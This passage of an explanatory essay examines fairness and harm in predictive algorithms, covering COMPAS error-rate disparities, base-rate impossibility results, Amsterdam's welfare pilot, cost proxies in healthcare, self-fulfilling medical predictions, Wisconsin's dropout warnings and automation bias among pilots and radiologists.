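Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people who passed the cameras were black. If half were, and the software treated everyone alike, at least eight of the ten false alerts would involve black people about 5.5 percent of the time. If 40 percent were black, this would happen about 1.2 percent of the time. In the 2021 census, 13.5 percent of Londoners were black, but the share may be much higher in some places where the force uses the cameras.

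Ten alerts are too few to estimate the difference precisely, but chance is unlikely to explain it unless about half of the passers-by were black. The algorithm may still not be the cause. If the watchlist contained many black people, a black passer-by would have had more chances of a false match, even if the software distinguished all faces equally well.

### COMPAS and two kinds of error

A system can be about equally accurate for two groups and still make different kinds of mistakes about them. The best-known example is COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica examined it in *Machine Bias* (2016). They obtained the scores of several thousand defendants in Broward County, Florida, and used public records to check which of them committed new crimes over the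 next two years.

The table is calculated from the counts ProPublica published, with a medium or high score treated as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 28% | 48% |

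The program's accuracy differs by only three points between black and white defendants. But among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white people were much more likely to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against black defendants.

Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, 2016) that its scores meant about the same for black and white defendants. In each group, about six in ten defendants with a medium or high score reoffended, so a judge had no reason to interpret such a score differently for a black defendant.

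In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared COMPAS with people who had no training in criminal justice. They recruited people online and gave them short descriptions of 1,000 of the same defendants, including age, sex and criminal history but not race. Twenty people judged each defendant, and their majority verdict was right 67 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. The majority verdict's false positive rate was 37 percent for black defendants and 27 percent for white ones.

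This gap was smaller than COMPAS's, but it shows that hiding a defendant's race does not make the error rates equal. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS.

### Why the rates cannot all be equal

ProPublica and Northpointe were both right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* that this kind of conflict is unavoidable when two groups have different base rates.

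With π, *d* and *f* again standing for the base rate, detection rate and false positive rate, true alarms make up π × *d* of all cases and false alarms (1 − π) × *f*. There are (1 − precision) / precision false alarms for each true one, so

(1 − π) × *f* = π × *d* × (1 − precision) / precision

Dividing both sides by 1 − π gives Chouldechova's formula:

*f* = π / (1 − π) × (1 − precision) / precision × *d*

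If two groups have the same precision and detection rate, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. In the next example, precision and the detection rate are both 70 percent.

| Per 1,000 people | Group A, base rate 50% | Group B, base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Reoffenders missed | 150 | 60 |
| Others flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Others not flagged | 350 | 740 |
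| False positive rate | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |

The formula also helps explain the COMPAS gap. The false positive rate for black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, which is the product of three ratios: 1.63 for the odds of reoffending, 1.38 for the share of reoffenders flagged, and 0.85 for false alarms per true alarm. Different base rates therefore explain much of the gap, but COMPAS also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

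The result means that no system can have the same precision, detection rate and false positive rate for groups with different base rates, unless it raises no false alarms or never flags a real case. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for probabilities in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three requirements: scores should be calibrated in each group, the average score of people who have the outcome should be the same in both groups, and the average score of people who do not have it should also be the same in both groups. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

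Despite both results, a developer can still make some of the rates equal. For example, a system could have a detection rate of 70 percent and a false positive rate of 30 percent in both groups. Its precision in group B would then be only 37 percent, so most of the people it flagged there would not reoffend.

The results also don't imply that a gap has to be large. If precision and the detection rate were 95 percent instead of 70, the false positive rates would be 5 and 1.25 percent. A developer who blames arithmetic for a large gap should therefore have to show that more accurate predictions are impossible.

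The base rates may be misleading. Public records show the crimes the police learned of, and if officers arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the recorded difference between the groups will be larger than the real one. The formula would still be true of the records. The same problem arises with other stand-ins, as when a health system uses the cost of patients' past care to measure how ill they are.

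### Is an unequal error rate unfair?

People who consider COMPAS unfair usually think of a defendant who will not reoffend. If she is black, COMPAS is nearly twice as likely to give her a score that could help keep her in jail as it would be if she were white. It does not help her that the scores are equally precise for both groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) therefore proposed that the detection rate and the false positive rate should be the same for every group.

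In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues philosophically for examining error rates. On her view, precision is relevant to what a judge should believe about a defendant, but fairness concerns how the judge treats people, including how the burden of mistakes is shared. She considers unequal error rates a sign of possible unfairness, but not proof of it.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) take the other side in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*. They mainly argue that a court can apply the same standard to everyone and still get unequal error rates. Suppose, for example, that in group A, 500 people have a 70 percent risk of reoffending and 500 have a 30 percent risk. In group B, 200 people have a 70 percent risk and 800 have a 7.5 percent risk. A court that detains everyone with a risk above 50 percent will produce exactly the error rates in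 the table, even though its risk estimates are perfectly calibrated and it ignores group membership.

To bring group A's false positive rate down to 7.5 percent, the court would have to release 375 of the 500 high-risk people in that group while still detaining everyone with the same risk in group B. Or it could raise group B's rate to 30 percent by detaining about 195 people whose risk is only 7.5 percent. Either way, it would treat people with the same risk differently because of their group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated from the Broward County data that, if the court detained the same number of people, equal false positive rates would lead to about 7 percent more violent crime than a single threshold.

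A false positive rate can also improve without helping anyone. Suppose the police arrest another 500 people from group A for trivial offences, and the system correctly rates all of them as low-risk. The group's false positive rate falls from 30 to 15 percent, but the system still wrongly flags the same 150 people.

This is a strong argument against demanding equal error rates in every case. But it depends on the risk estimates being right, and calibration alone does not ensure that. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives an example from lending. A bank that wanted to avoid black customers could score applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. The scores might be calibrated for both black and white applicants, but the bank would turn away many black applicants who would have repaid a loan.

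The base rate argument also does not excuse the results for the Police National Database. All the searches behind those false positive rates were for people who were not in the database, so the rates could not reflect differences in criminal behaviour. The software was worse at telling some people apart. The cause is harder to establish with COMPAS, and a gap in error rates is a reason to examine the records and the information behind the scores before deciding whether the program is unfair.

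### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Even when developers agree on which rates should be equal, a model adjusted to equalize them may not keep them equal on new cases. In *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe an unusually careful attempt to build a fair model. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications that needed further investigation. It hoped to investigate fewer people and to treat them more fairly than its caseworkers did.

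The developers trained the model on past investigations and did not give it applicants' nationality or gender. In tests, it still wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. The developers then made some cases in the training data count more than others, and the difference largely disappeared.

In 2023 the city tried the adjusted model on about 1,600 new applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did not reduce the number of investigations, and it was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The city ended the project.

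The reversal may have occurred because new applicants differed from the people in the old investigations, so weights that balanced the errors on the old data did not balance them on the new. Chance may also have played a part, because only some of the 1,600 applications were wrongly flagged, and dividing those by nationality and gender leaves few in each group.

Amsterdam learned of the new bias only because it tested the model on real applications and kept measuring errors by group. If it had relied on the second round of tests, it would have deployed the model believing it was fair. This was one failed pilot, so it does not show that such adjustments never work.

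An advisory council that included welfare recipients opposed the project because it treated applicants as suspects. Equal error rates across groups would not have answered this objection, which was about how the city treated all applicants.

### The limits of testing by group

Measuring error rates for each group takes many more people than measuring an overall average. The National Physical Laboratory's false positive rate of 9.9 percent for black women came from 60 volunteers, with a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 5 to 15 percent. The laboratory could not tell whether the 5.5 percent rate for black people as a whole was really higher than the 4 percent rate for Asian people.

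Finding no errors in a small group is weak evidence too. If none of *n* people suffers an error, the true rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

before a result that good would become surprising (less than a 5 percent chance). The laboratory's volunteers included 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity, for whom it gave no separate result. Even if the software had made no mistakes about any of them, an error rate of 12 percent would have remained possible.

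A small test can make a system look fairer than it is. One of the laboratory's criteria counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, and that criterion is easier to meet with fewer volunteers. At a threshold of 0.85, the false positive rate was 1.2 percent for black women and zero for black men and for white people of both sexes. The laboratory considered the ethnic differences at that threshold too small to count as significant. With several thousand volunteers, the same differences might well have been significant.

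Dividing people by one characteristic at a time can hide the group most at risk. The rate of 5.5 percent for black people combines 9.9 percent for black women with 0.4 percent for black men. Someone who saw only the combined figure would underestimate the risk to black women and greatly overestimate the risk to black men.

But every further division makes the groups smaller. Two sexes, five ethnic categories and four age bands make 40 groups, so 401 volunteers would give about ten people per group. Testing many groups also produces false findings. Even with no real differences, 40 independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent level would yield two significant results on average.

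Researchers also cannot compare groups that their data do not record. NIST's data do not include ethnicity, so NIST uses country of birth, and only for countries with little recent migration from other continents. This makes the groups easier to interpret, but it leaves out people born in countries such as France, the UK and the United States, where many of the systems are in use. Users also learn little about people of mixed ancestry. Methods that search for clusters of errors, like the one Salaudeen and colleagues applied to X-rays, do not need group labels, but someone still has to work out what the people in a cluster have in common.

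## Can an accurate prediction still cause harm?

People can do harm by acting on a system's predictions even when it predicts its target accurately and equally well for every group. The target may be a poor measure of what they care about, or past treatment may have hidden how much danger someone is in. Acting on a prediction can also make it come true, and sometimes nobody knows what action would help.

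### Costs as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. These programmes are expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to help choose whom to enrol. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these algorithms. It used a patient's insurance records from one year, but not their race, to predict their medical costs in the next. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted costs qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

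The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital with their later costs and health. The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 percent of scores, black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, while white patients with the same score had 3.8.

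Care for black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes lead black patients to receive less care. A more accurate prediction of costs would still have reproduced this difference.

To estimate how many more black patients should have qualified, the researchers ran a simulation in which they replaced white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it, until black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. Black patients then made up 46.5 percent of those who qualified automatically, up from 17.7 percent. A real algorithm would probably close only part of this gap, because the simulation used health records from the year the algorithm had to predict.

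In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, each to predict a different target. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The illness algorithm was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the cost algorithm.

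*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies ideas from the social sciences to such targets. Nobody can measure a person's need for care directly, so a developer has to infer it from something observable, such as costs, diagnoses or blood tests. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists the qualities that Jacobs and Wallach look for in a stand-in, which include agreeing with other measures of the same concept, covering every relevant aspect of it, and not picking up anything else. Medical costs do agree with other measures of need, since sicker patients usually cost more to treat. But they leave out untreated illnesses, and they also reflect how easily a patient can get care.

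*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) compares this kind of fault to statistical bias. More insurance records would make the estimate of a patient's costs more precise but no closer to her needs.

Cost was a defensible target if the health systems mainly wanted to save money. But according to Obermeyer and colleagues, the programmes work mostly by preventing emergencies, and they increase some other costs. Avoidable emergency costs would therefore have been a target closer to that purpose. Predicting illness also involves assuming that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care.

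### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

Even when a model is trained to predict the right outcome, effective treatment can hide a risk in its data. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one of these models learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients in the data, because hospitals usually put them straight into intensive care.

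Suppose a hospital has always given intensive care to pneumonia patients with asthma, and 6 percent of them die. With ordinary care, 20 percent would die. The hospital's other pneumonia patients receive ordinary care, and 10 percent of them die. A model trained on the hospital's records will correctly predict a 6 percent risk for the asthma patients and a 10 percent risk for the others. If the hospital then reserves intensive care for patients with a risk above 8 percent, the asthma patients will lose it, and 20 percent of them will die instead of 6 percent.

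The model learns the risk under past practice. If doctors gave a treatment to a share *t* of some group of patients, and chose them at random within the group, then

risk in the records = *t* × risk with treatment + (1 − *t*) × risk without treatment

All the asthma patients received intensive care (*t* = 1), so the records show only their risk with treatment. Adding *t* as an input would not solve the problem, because the model would still have no data from which to learn their 20 percent risk without treatment.

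*Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* calls such predictions self-defeating because acting on them makes them false. The hospital could notice that asthma patients were dying more often than the model predicted, but by then some would have died unnecessarily.

The researchers discovered the problem because the model consisted of rules that people could read. They had also trained neural networks, which were the most accurate models but much harder to inspect. They decided not to use the networks on patients, because the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew about.

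### Predictions that come true because people act on them

A prediction can also look better because of the harm it causes. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will die, when 55 would die with treatment and 80 without it. The hospital has always treated such patients, but now spares them the treatment because the predictions make it seem futile. As a result, 25 more patients die, and the share of correct predictions rises from 55 to 80 percent.

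Suppose the model also predicts that another 100 patients will survive. The hospital continues to treat them, and 20 of them die.

| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital treats only the predicted survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 predicted to die | 55 | 80 |
| Deaths among 100 predicted to survive | 20 | 20 |
| Overall accuracy | 67.5% | 80% |
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.80 |

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe how an accurate prediction could lead to harm when radiotherapy is given to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital might reserve it for those with the longest expected survival. A model would correctly predict that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital would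 withhold treatment from the patients it could help most. The difference in survival between patients with fast-growing and slow-growing tumours would grow, and the model would seem to have improved.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can harm patients without any fall in its AUC. Their proof covers a simple setting in which the mix of patients stays the same and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour grows fast. Before the model, doctors treat either everyone or no one. With the model, they treat only patients on one side of a threshold. If doctors reserve a treatment for patients with a good predicted outcome, and the treatment harms nobody, the AUC never falls, as long as neither outcome is certain in either group. The model causes harm whenever patients who lose the treatment would have benefited from it. These results hold however accurate the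 model was on the old data.

A model can also score worse because it helps patients. Suppose the hospital in the example had not been treating the patients who were likely to die, and began treating them because of the model. Deaths among these patients would fall from 80 to 55, and the AUC would fall from 0.80 to 0.69. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that had saved 25 lives.

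Within the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC implies.

| Patients treated under the model | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a poor predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
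| Those with a poor predicted outcome | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

Calibration gives a better warning. If the model had correctly given the first 100 patients a 55 percent risk of death, the hospital would see 80 deaths instead of the predicted 55. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction can't have improved treatment. Either no group's treatment changed, or the changes made no difference to outcomes. A model that is meant to save lives should therefore become miscalibrated, because fewer patients die than it predicted.

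Retraining the model on the new data would remove this warning, because the model would then correctly predict a risk of 80 percent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival, and a model puts people who have had a stem-cell transplant below that limit. These patients will do worse because they don't get ECMO. If the technology later improves enough to save some of them, the hospital will have no data that shows this.

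A prediction can stop doctors from learning even when it does not change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes between cases where acting on a prediction changes the outcome and those where it changes only how the outcome came about. If treatment never kills anyone who would otherwise live, 55 of the 80 patients who died untreated would have died even with treatment. The doctors can't tell which ones, and every death seems to confirm that treatment would have been futile.

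The evidence for self-fulfilling models of this kind is theoretical. In addition to their proofs, Van Amsterdam and colleagues ran simulations with realistic treatment effects, in which the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1, but they did not study real hospitals. The proofs don't cover models with many features, or hospitals that were already treating some patients and not others. The results show that a good AUC after a model is introduced is not evidence that the model is safe, but they don't show how often hospitals use harmful models.

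### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

People may also act on an accurate prediction and achieve little. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) ran a Dropout Early Warning System for the state's public schools. It used more than 40 features, such as test scores, family income and race, to estimate each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. Schools could look up each student's estimate on a website, along with a label of low, moderate or high risk. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using data on about 215,000 students.

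The labels were informative. Nearly 97 percent of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of moderate-risk and fewer than 70 percent of high-risk students, and the AUC was 0.80. The system underestimated students' chances of graduating, but this mattered less than their order, because schools used the scores to decide whom to help first. (The order did have a fault, since it put white students ahead of non-white students who were just as likely to drop out.)

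Finding out whether the labels helped anyone is harder. Comparing high-risk students with the rest would be misleading, because the system had picked them out as likely to drop out. Perdomo and colleagues therefore used regression discontinuity, which compares students just on either side of the cutoff for the label. The system labelled a student high-risk if her estimated chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 0.03, was below 0.785. A student with an estimate of 0.754 got the label and one with 0.756 did not, although the two were practically alike. If schools gave effective help to high-risk students, those just below the cutoff should graduate at a higher rate than those just above it. The researchers took students within 0.01 of the cutoff, fitted a line to the graduation rates on each side, and measured the gap between the lines at the cutoff.

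The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. The moderate-risk label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points compared with the low-risk label, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. These results are compatible with slight harm, no effect or a substantial benefit. About 11 percent of students had the high-risk label, so if it raised their graduation rate by 4.8 points, the state's rate would rise by about half a point.

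The method may overstate the benefit. If a counsellor spends an hour with a high-risk student instead of a moderate-risk one, a gap in graduation rates may appear at the cutoff even though the total number of graduates stays the same. The method also measures the effect only for students near the cutoff, and the label's effect may have been larger or smaller for those at much higher risk.

Schools may not have known what to do for the students. DPI recommended starting with the high-risk group, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that DPI gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what the schools did. Perdomo and colleagues also cite two randomized trials of similar systems, in 73 and 41 schools, which found little effect beyond a small reduction in absence.

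Some students disliked the label itself. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, who grew up in Milwaukee, as saying, "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them". If the label discouraged students who knew about it, the estimate of 4.8 points includes that effect.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual predictions. They trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as school size and local income. Of the 11 percent of students whom the full model rated most at risk, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent for the model without individual features. The full model was better at finding future dropouts, but if extra help raised every student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage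 points, helping either group would produce five more graduates per 100 students.

Nobody has tested this argument's assumption that help works equally well in both groups. The students chosen by school had better attendance and test scores, so they might respond better to help or need it less. Targeting whole schools also misses struggling students in good schools. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying the result to places such as New York City, because it depends on how segregated Wisconsin's school districts are. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10 percent of its dropouts.

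Wisconsin DPI paused the system in October 2023, telling districts that it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and students. Wisconsin DPI's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal* reports that the state's on-time graduation rate reached a record 92 percent in 2024–25. Most of those graduates were in middle school while the system was still running, so the record rate is not evidence that the warnings were useless.

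### The case against predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a more general argument in *Against Predictive Optimization*. By this term they mean the use of machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about her on that basis, as courts do with COMPAS. Developers sell such systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues argue that the same seven flaws keep undermining these claims:

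- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The target may not match what people care about.
- The people in the training data may differ from those the system is used on.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict.
- Error rates may differ between groups.
- People may be unable to challenge a decision.
- People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

They concluded in 2023 that such a system is illegitimate by default, unless its developer can explain how it avoids these flaws. *AI cannot predict the future* describes 27 questions they wrote to help developers and critics check this. In the abstract of the 2024 version, they argue instead that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms". This claim is more useful in public debate because someone who disagrees with their values can still check whether a system delivers what its developer promised.

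The Wisconsin system supports only part of their case. It predicted graduation fairly well, despite the general difficulty of predicting social outcomes. Its main problem was turning those predictions into help for students, which a better model would not have fixed.

A defender of these systems can reply that someone has to make the decision anyway, and that people may do worse without an algorithm. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* points out that doctors' judgments can also be self-fulfilling. If doctors stop treating a patient because they consider treatment futile, her death will seem to prove them right. An algorithm that learns from the results of its own decisions could make this problem worse. According to the paper, developers might reduce the problem to the level found in doctors' predictions by giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions had influenced.

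Obermeyer and colleagues provide some evidence about human judgment. Of the patients who entered the care programme, 19.2 percent were black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, so doctors corrected the algorithm's bias only slightly, if at all. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic illnesses would have given 26.9 percent. But the doctors were working with the algorithm's scores, and administrative rules also affected enrolment, so these figures don't show whom the doctors would have chosen on their own.

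Removing an algorithm may not improve decisions, but this is a defence of a particular system only if someone has compared that system's results with those of people working without it. In Amsterdam's welfare pilot, the caseworkers did as well as the model. A flawed algorithm can also do more damage than a flawed doctor, because every hospital that uses it repeats the same mistake. By industry estimates, American health systems apply risk-prediction tools like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied to about 200 million people a year.

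Wisconsin could also direct help without relying on individual predictions or unaided judgment. For example, it could give more money to the schools with the most dropouts and open some services to everyone who asks.

### What will happen if we act?

A model trained on past records predicts what will happen if people go on acting as they did. Someone deciding whether to act needs to know what will happen if she does and if she doesn't. In an invented example, a hospital has 300 patients but can treat only 100.

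| 100 patients in each group | Deaths without treatment | Deaths with treatment | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 88 | 2 |
| Group B | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Group C | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The hospital can save 25 lives by treating group B. If it treats the patients at highest risk, it will choose group A and save two, and if it treats those with the best prospects, it will choose group C and save one. Even perfectly accurate predictions of who will die without treatment would not show that it should choose group B.

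Risk is sometimes a good guide to who will benefit most from treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention cholesterol-lowering drugs, which are expected to help people at high risk of heart disease more than people at low risk. If a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks in every group, it will prevent five among 100 people with a 20 percent risk but only one among 100 with a 4 percent risk. Doctors can then use a risk model to decide whom to treat first, provided it predicts risk for people not taking the drug.

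A prediction of what will happen is also enough when the action can't affect the outcome. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only an accurate forecast, because carrying one won't change the weather.

In most other cases, a prediction of how much an action will help is much harder to check than an ordinary prediction. A hospital can either treat a patient or not, so it never sees both outcomes for the same person. Its records therefore don't show how much each patient would benefit from treatment, and nobody can calculate a model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with them. Researchers have to compare similar groups of treated and untreated patients, ideally in a randomized trial. To find out whether the model itself helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving it to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers'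 patients.

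## Why do people treat automated output as correct?

Hospitals and police forces usually leave the final decision to a person, who could catch the system's mistakes. A radiologist can look at the X-ray herself, and an officer can compare a passer-by's face with the watchlist photo. But people often follow wrong advice from a machine even when they have the evidence against it in front of them. They also sometimes stop using a good machine after seeing it make mistakes, so a general faith in technology can't be the whole explanation.

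### Five explanations

S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State University, whom Rogers quotes in *PSU study*, blames the "machine heuristic", the rule of thumb that machines are objective, neutral and infallible. Other psychologists describe a "perfect automation schema", the expectation that a machine will almost never fail. The table lists three more explanations that don't depend on beliefs about machines in general.

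| Explanation | Why people accept the output | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Machine heuristic | They think machines are objective and precise | They accept output from an unfamiliar machine and don't look for bias |
| Perfect automation schema | They expect almost no errors | Trust starts high and falls steeply after a visible error |
| Saved effort | Checking takes work | They check more when it is easy or when accuracy pays |
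| Shared responsibility | They feel that the machine is in charge of part of the task | People who feel less responsible make more errors, and adding a colleague may not help |
| Learning | This machine has usually been right | Trust grows with each correct output |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. The machine heuristic and the perfect automation schema are the hardest to tell apart, because both predict that people will trust a machine they have never used. Their predictions differ more after the machine makes a mistake. Someone who expected perfection should lose trust quickly, while someone who thinks machines are objective may dismiss the mistake as a glitch.

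Saving effort doesn't require any false belief. Let *e* be the chance that an output is wrong, *L* the loss from an undetected error and *c* the cost of a check that would reveal it. Checking is worthwhile when

*e* × *L* > *c*

If a check takes a minute and an undetected error wastes an hour, checking saves time only when more than one output in 60 is wrong. A user who has seen several hundred correct outputs may reasonably conclude that the machine's error rate is lower than that, and stop checking. But she will then stop discovering errors, so the machine's record will look perfect to her even if its performance gets worse.

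### A flight simulator with an unreliable assistant

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored events and recommended actions. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half had the computer's help. The researchers told these students that the computer could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

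Out of 100 events, the computer failed to report six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Researchers call it an omission error when someone misses a problem that the machine failed to report, and a commission error when someone follows a wrong instruction.

| Average per student | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Omission errors on the six unannounced events | 2.4 | 0.2 |
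| Commission errors on the six wrong instructions | 3.9 | Not possible |
| Correct responses overall, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23 percent followed every one. By Skitka's figures, students with the computer did worse than those without it only when the computer failed. They did better overall because it helped them with the many events it got right, although the abstract of the 1999 paper states that people without the computer did better.

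The perfect automation schema does not explain these errors well. The students estimated afterwards that the computer's instructions were right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. They underestimated the machine and still followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. (They may have thought better of it earlier in the session.)

The results fit the shared responsibility explanation better. Students who said that the computer had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, as did those who believed the computer made them more accurate (correlations between 0.44 and 0.66). But the students answered these questions at the end, so those who had relied on the computer may just have been describing what they had done.

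In a second experiment, two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone. Crew members may have left the checking to each other, but the second person also had 75 multiplication problems to solve and may have been too busy to watch the gauges. Telling participants that they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce commission errors, and neither did showing the word "Verify" next to each instruction. Participants who had automation bias explained to them followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those given the normal training. No kind of training reduced omission errors.

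Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether holding professional pilots accountable would reduce their errors, and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for their performance did double-check more often and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and such pilots may be more careful in other ways too. Pilots also tended to remember seeing evidence that had not been there, so asking people afterwards whether they checked is unreliable.

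### Failing to look, or looking and disbelieving?

A student who follows a computer's wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and believed the computer instead. To separate these possibilities, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a pilot's computer reports a fire in one engine while the gauges show that the other engine is failing. The students decided which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the scenario, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

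On average, participants showed no preference for the computer. Most followed the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable, they followed each about equally often. Skitka concludes that students in the flight task had probably failed to check the gauges, which supports the saved-effort explanation. However, the choice was much easier in the scenario, because participants saw both readings side by side and were told how reliable each was.

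In two similar scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power station, people leaned towards acting when one source recommended it and the other recommended doing nothing. They did so whether the recommendation to act came from the computer or the gauges. The computer in the flight task always recommended acting, so some of the students' commission errors may have had little to do with trust in machines.

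### Radiologists with a bad adviser

Radiologists have to look at the relevant evidence, because their task is to examine the image. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image had a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

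| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made a large difference when the advice was wrong but almost none when it was right. This fits the explanation that people follow advice to save effort, since experts need less effort to notice an implausible rating. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow ratings that were too high, perhaps partly because a beginner feels safer sending a healthy woman for more tests than overruling a warning of cancer.

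Diagnostic Imaging points out that the radiologists never rated images without advice. Some of the images that came with wrong advice may have been difficult anyway, and correct advice must have helped with some of the others. The table therefore shows how much the radiologists' accuracy depended on the advice, but not how much worse they did than they would have alone.

A newer experiment suggests that AI advice also changes how carefully radiologists look. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median cancer detection rate fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI missed the cancers. Eye tracking showed that the radiologists looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

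### Doctors who had learned about AI's mistakes

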